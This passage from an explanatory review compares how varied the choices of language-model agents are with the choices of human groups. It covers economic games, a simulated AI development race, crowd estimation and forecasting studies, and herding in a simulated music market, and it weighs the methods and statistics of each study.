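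| Model | Average request | Standard deviation | Divergence from people (JS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 19.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 19.01 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.99 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.51 | 2.57 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o trained on the human choices | 17.42 | 1.45 | 0.01 |

GPT-4 chose 19 every time. Its divergence of 0.50 from the human group implies that about 12% of the people also chose 19, so the total variation distance between the two is 0.88. GPT-3.5's answers varied more than the human answers but were hardly any closer to them. Its explanations often misstated the rules, so some of the variation came from errors about the rules.

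Mixing models would have added variety in some cases. GPT-4 almost always made the same choice as Claude 3 Opus but almost never the same choice as Claude 3 Sonnet. But when Gao and colleagues repeated the test in October 2024, Sonnet's average had moved from 19.99 to 19.03, so a group made up of GPT-4 and Sonnet, which had contained two distinct types in April, now contained only one.

Gao and colleagues found that demographic personas did not make the models' requests more varied. They recruited 143 more people, recorded details such as age, income and religion, and gave those details to the models. Translating the game into Chinese had a bigger effect, changing GPT-4's request from 19 to 20 almost every time.

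Only the GPT-4o model that Gao and colleagues had trained on the same 108 human choices made requests that were statistically indistinguishable from people's. Its copies were still not distinct agents, because they all drew from the same distribution.

The human data have a similar gap. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) uses thousands of human choices from many variants of this game, but almost every participant made only one request, so the data can't separate lasting differences between people from random variation.

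### Games of generosity, trust and risk

The best-known comparison of chatbots and people in games is a 2024 paper by Mei, Xie, Yuan and Jackson, *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. Its games include dividing money with a stranger, making and accepting offers, trusting a partner with money, and contributing to a common fund. In another, the bomb risk game, a player opens some of 100 boxes and earns money for each one, but loses everything if one of them contains the bomb. Opening 50 boxes gives the highest average winnings.

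*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites Mei and colleagues as evidence that GPT-4 reproduces human distributions, though with a tendency to be more generous and cooperative. Mei and colleagues' main test can't establish that GPT-4 reproduces these distributions, because it rewards typical behaviour. It compares a randomly drawn model choice with a randomly drawn human choice, and the model wins if its choice is more common among people. Suppose 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A person drawn at random wins against another person 31% of the time. A model that always chooses A wins 50% of the time, so it scores higher than a person even though its choices never vary.

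Newer models show this pattern. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had eight recent language models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, play each of seven roles from these games 50 times. Several models won more often than people did because their choices clustered around the most common human choice. The researchers also tested decision models, which output a probability for each option instead of writing text. The four best decision models won less often than any language model, but their distributions of choices were closer to the human distribution in 79 of 80 comparisons by Wasserstein distance.

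That second result needs some caution because in some games people's choices were spread almost evenly, so choosing at random also scored well. Copies of a decision model, like copies of the trained GPT-4o, are also all the same agent, even when the spread of their choices looks human.

Personas didn't guarantee variety in a related test. Saxena and colleagues gave the models 1,000 personas, built from attributes such as age, education and income, and asked how each would respond to an unexpected change in earnings. The researchers measured the mismatch with real households by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Picking evenly among the seven possible answers scored 0.66. Every language model except GLM Flash and Gemini Argon did worse, scoring from 1.22 to 2.47. The score rises sharply when a model never picks some of the options, but that is also the fault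 that matters most if the goal is a varied population.

Models from different developers behave differently. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models with the human data from Mei and colleagues. DeepSeek contributed more to the common fund than people did, and Qwen contributed less. In the bomb game, GPT and Llama opened fewer boxes than people did, while DeepSeek and Qwen mostly opened 50. A mixture of the four would therefore be more varied than copies of any one model, but its choices would fall into a few clusters instead of a continuous spread.

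### Patterns of play over many rounds

One-round games can't show how agents respond to each other. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a race between two companies. In each round, a company chooses safe development, which moves it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moves it one and a half steps and gives a larger immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds and then ends at a random time. The leader wins a large prize but may lose everything, and this risk grows with its share of unsafe choices.

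Seven models each played 60 times, and the researchers compared their first five rounds with those of 340 people from an earlier experiment. A clustering program sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns.

| Population | Unsafe choices | Patterns of play |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | All eleven |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% of games fitted no pattern |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | All games in two patterns |
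| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 93% of games in two patterns |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 95% of games in three patterns |

The three Gemini models chose unsafe development 73% to 83% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano's average was almost the same as the human average, but people mainly responded to the opponent's previous move, while no single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well.

The table exaggerates the gap in variety between people and models. There were more than five times as many people as games per model, and a larger sample contains more patterns. The patterns also include the opponent's moves, and each model played against a copy of itself, so its opponents varied as little as it did. Some gap would probably remain without these differences, because individual people's rates of unsafe choices covered almost the whole possible range at each level of risk, while each model's rates stayed within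 a fairly narrow band.

Personas had a large effect here because they described an attitude to risk. When leading a race with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time without a persona, 6% with a cautious persona and 63% with a bold one. The total variation distance between cautious and bold leaders was 0.57. These personas nearly specified the choice, whereas the demographic personas in the money request game left the models to work out what a 40-year-old with a given income would do.

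A researcher who writes personas for the agents also decides how the population behaves. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used a foraging task with a risk of capture. Without personas, Llama-3.3-70B was more cautious than people. With risk personas, the agents ventured further than people and were captured more often. However, half of the 800 agents had received a "risky" persona, so a different mix would have changed the average.

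### Repeated guesses and crowds

Estimation tasks have right answers, so researchers can test whether combining agents' guesses reduces the error. Sampling one model repeatedly is like asking one person the same question twice, which Edward Vul and Harold Pashler did in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008). They asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second guess without advance warning, some immediately and others three weeks later.

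The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. A second guess made immediately gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and one made three weeks later gave about a third.

These fractions imply rough correlations. Averaging two equally accurate guesses whose errors have correlation ρ lowers the squared error by a fraction (1 − ρ)/2. If different people's errors were uncorrelated, a tenth of the benefit would imply a correlation of 0.9 between the errors in one person's two guesses, so the two guesses would be worth 1.05 independent ones. A third of the benefit would imply a correlation of 0.67, and the two guesses would be worth 1.2 independent ones. People share some errors, so the true correlations are probably higher and the equivalent numbers of independent guesses lower.

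Vul and Pashler attribute the effect of the delay to people forgetting their first guess and so relying on it less. A fresh copy of a language model has no earlier guess to rely on, so the three-week condition is the fairer comparison. Yet in Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation study, the correlation between copies of the median model was about 0.91, close to the figure for people who answered again immediately. The questions were different, so this is only a loose parallel.

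*Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) tested a crowd of three models that could read images (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B). The models estimated people's weights, objects' weights and product prices from photographs, with 100 images for each task. The median of the three models' answers at temperature 0 beat 68% of the models' individual guesses on average. The study had no human baseline, but it mentions a 2019 study by Simoiu and colleagues in which the median of a human crowd beat 65% of individual guesses.

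The two percentages are not directly comparable. For the product prices, each image had only three guesses, so the median was the middle guess, which can never be the furthest from the truth. If all three models always erred in the same direction, the median would beat one guess, lose to one and tie with itself, which gives 67% if the tie counts as a success. Three independent, unbiased and equally accurate guessers would reach 83% by the same count. The models reached 69% without the product's name and 71% with it, which is weak evidence of independent errors. In a large human crowd that always erred in one direction, the median would beat only 50% of the guesses, so the human result of 65% is more impressive.

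Repeated sampling at higher temperatures did not significantly improve on the three temperature-0 answers, but adding the product's name cut the crowd's average error on prices from 88% to 45% of the true price. If every agent lacks the same fact, supplying it can improve the crowd's estimate more than adding agents.

In a 2024 forecasting study by Schoenegger and colleagues, summarised by Talebirad and colleagues, twelve language models gave probabilities for 31 yes-or-no questions about future events, and 925 people answered the same questions over three months. The two crowds' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable, but with so few questions, the study could have detected only a fairly large difference. Equal accuracy also wouldn't mean that the crowds contained the same number of independent forecasters, because a few good forecasters can be as accurate as many mediocre ones.

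The researchers also showed the models the human crowd's median forecast. This helped, but averaging the human and machine forecasts gave more accurate results. That suggests the two crowds made partly different mistakes, and that the models didn't make full use of the human median when they revised their forecasts.

### A music market with visible choices

The people and models in most of these crowds answered separately, but in a market, early choices influence later ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the 2006 Music Lab experiment, in which people chose among unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets. In the October 2026 version, each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite types of music. The agent looked at 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to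 recommend.

Each of 13 models supplied the agents for 17 separate "worlds". In one world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations. In eight worlds of 720 agents, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In another eight, the list also put the most recommended songs first.

Without social information, a population's choices were very predictable. Two random halves of the 1,440 agents gave each song almost the same share of recommendations. When agents could see counts, recommendations within a world became more concentrated on a few songs, in 12 of the 13 models with counts alone and in all 13 with ranked lists. Outcomes also differed more between worlds, because different songs happened to do well early on. With ranked lists, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than did its popularity among agents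 that chose alone, in all 13 models.

These worlds all had the same model and the same method of generating personas, so the variation between them shows how little independent judgement each one contained, not that their agents had different tastes. Differences between independent samples shrink with the square root of the sample size. If social information made the differences between worlds ten times as large, worlds of 720 agents would vary as much as worlds of 720/10², or about seven, independent agents.

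People also followed the crowd in the original experiment, but usually less than the models did. When counts were visible, the models' recommendations shifted from choices made alone about nine times as much as people's did. When the lists were also ranked, they shifted about four times as much. Models that reason before answering shifted less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with ranked lists. In 15 of 16 human worlds, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did, while the models showed no consistent improvement.

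The comparison with people is only approximate, because people listened to real songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics. Varied personas did not prevent herding among the agents. Since every agent had a persona, the results don't show whether personas made herding weaker or stronger.

### From short games to longer tasks

None of these studies tested the same agents on both a short game and a long piece of work, such as several days of programming. The race game offers some indirect evidence, because each choice affects the rounds that follow. When Pham and colleagues gave some agents a card stating the immediate consequences of each action, only 3.3% of first-round choices changed, but the share of unsafe choices over whole races rose from 52% to 61%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the true effect could be small.

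In another test, the researchers presented the same game to one small Qwen model as several different stories. The first-round choices matched, but over whole races the rate of unsafe choices differed by up to 34 percentage points from a version without a story. When the researchers presented recorded positions and asked for a single choice, the largest difference was 17 points. Feedback could explain the larger gap in live play, since one unusual choice creates a new situation that calls for further unusual choices. Confusion may also explain some of the gap, because the model correctly updated the state of the game only 12.5% of the time in a separate check.

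Agents that look identical in a one-round game may therefore behave differently in longer work. Agents may also become more alike, as in the music market, where those with different personas converged once they saw each other's choices. Distances measured in isolated games could thus understate or overstate the differences between agents on a team that works together for a week.

A direct test would measure the distance between each pair of agents in repeated short games and again in long tasks, then check whether the same pairs were furthest apart in both. Each agent would have to do the long tasks several times.
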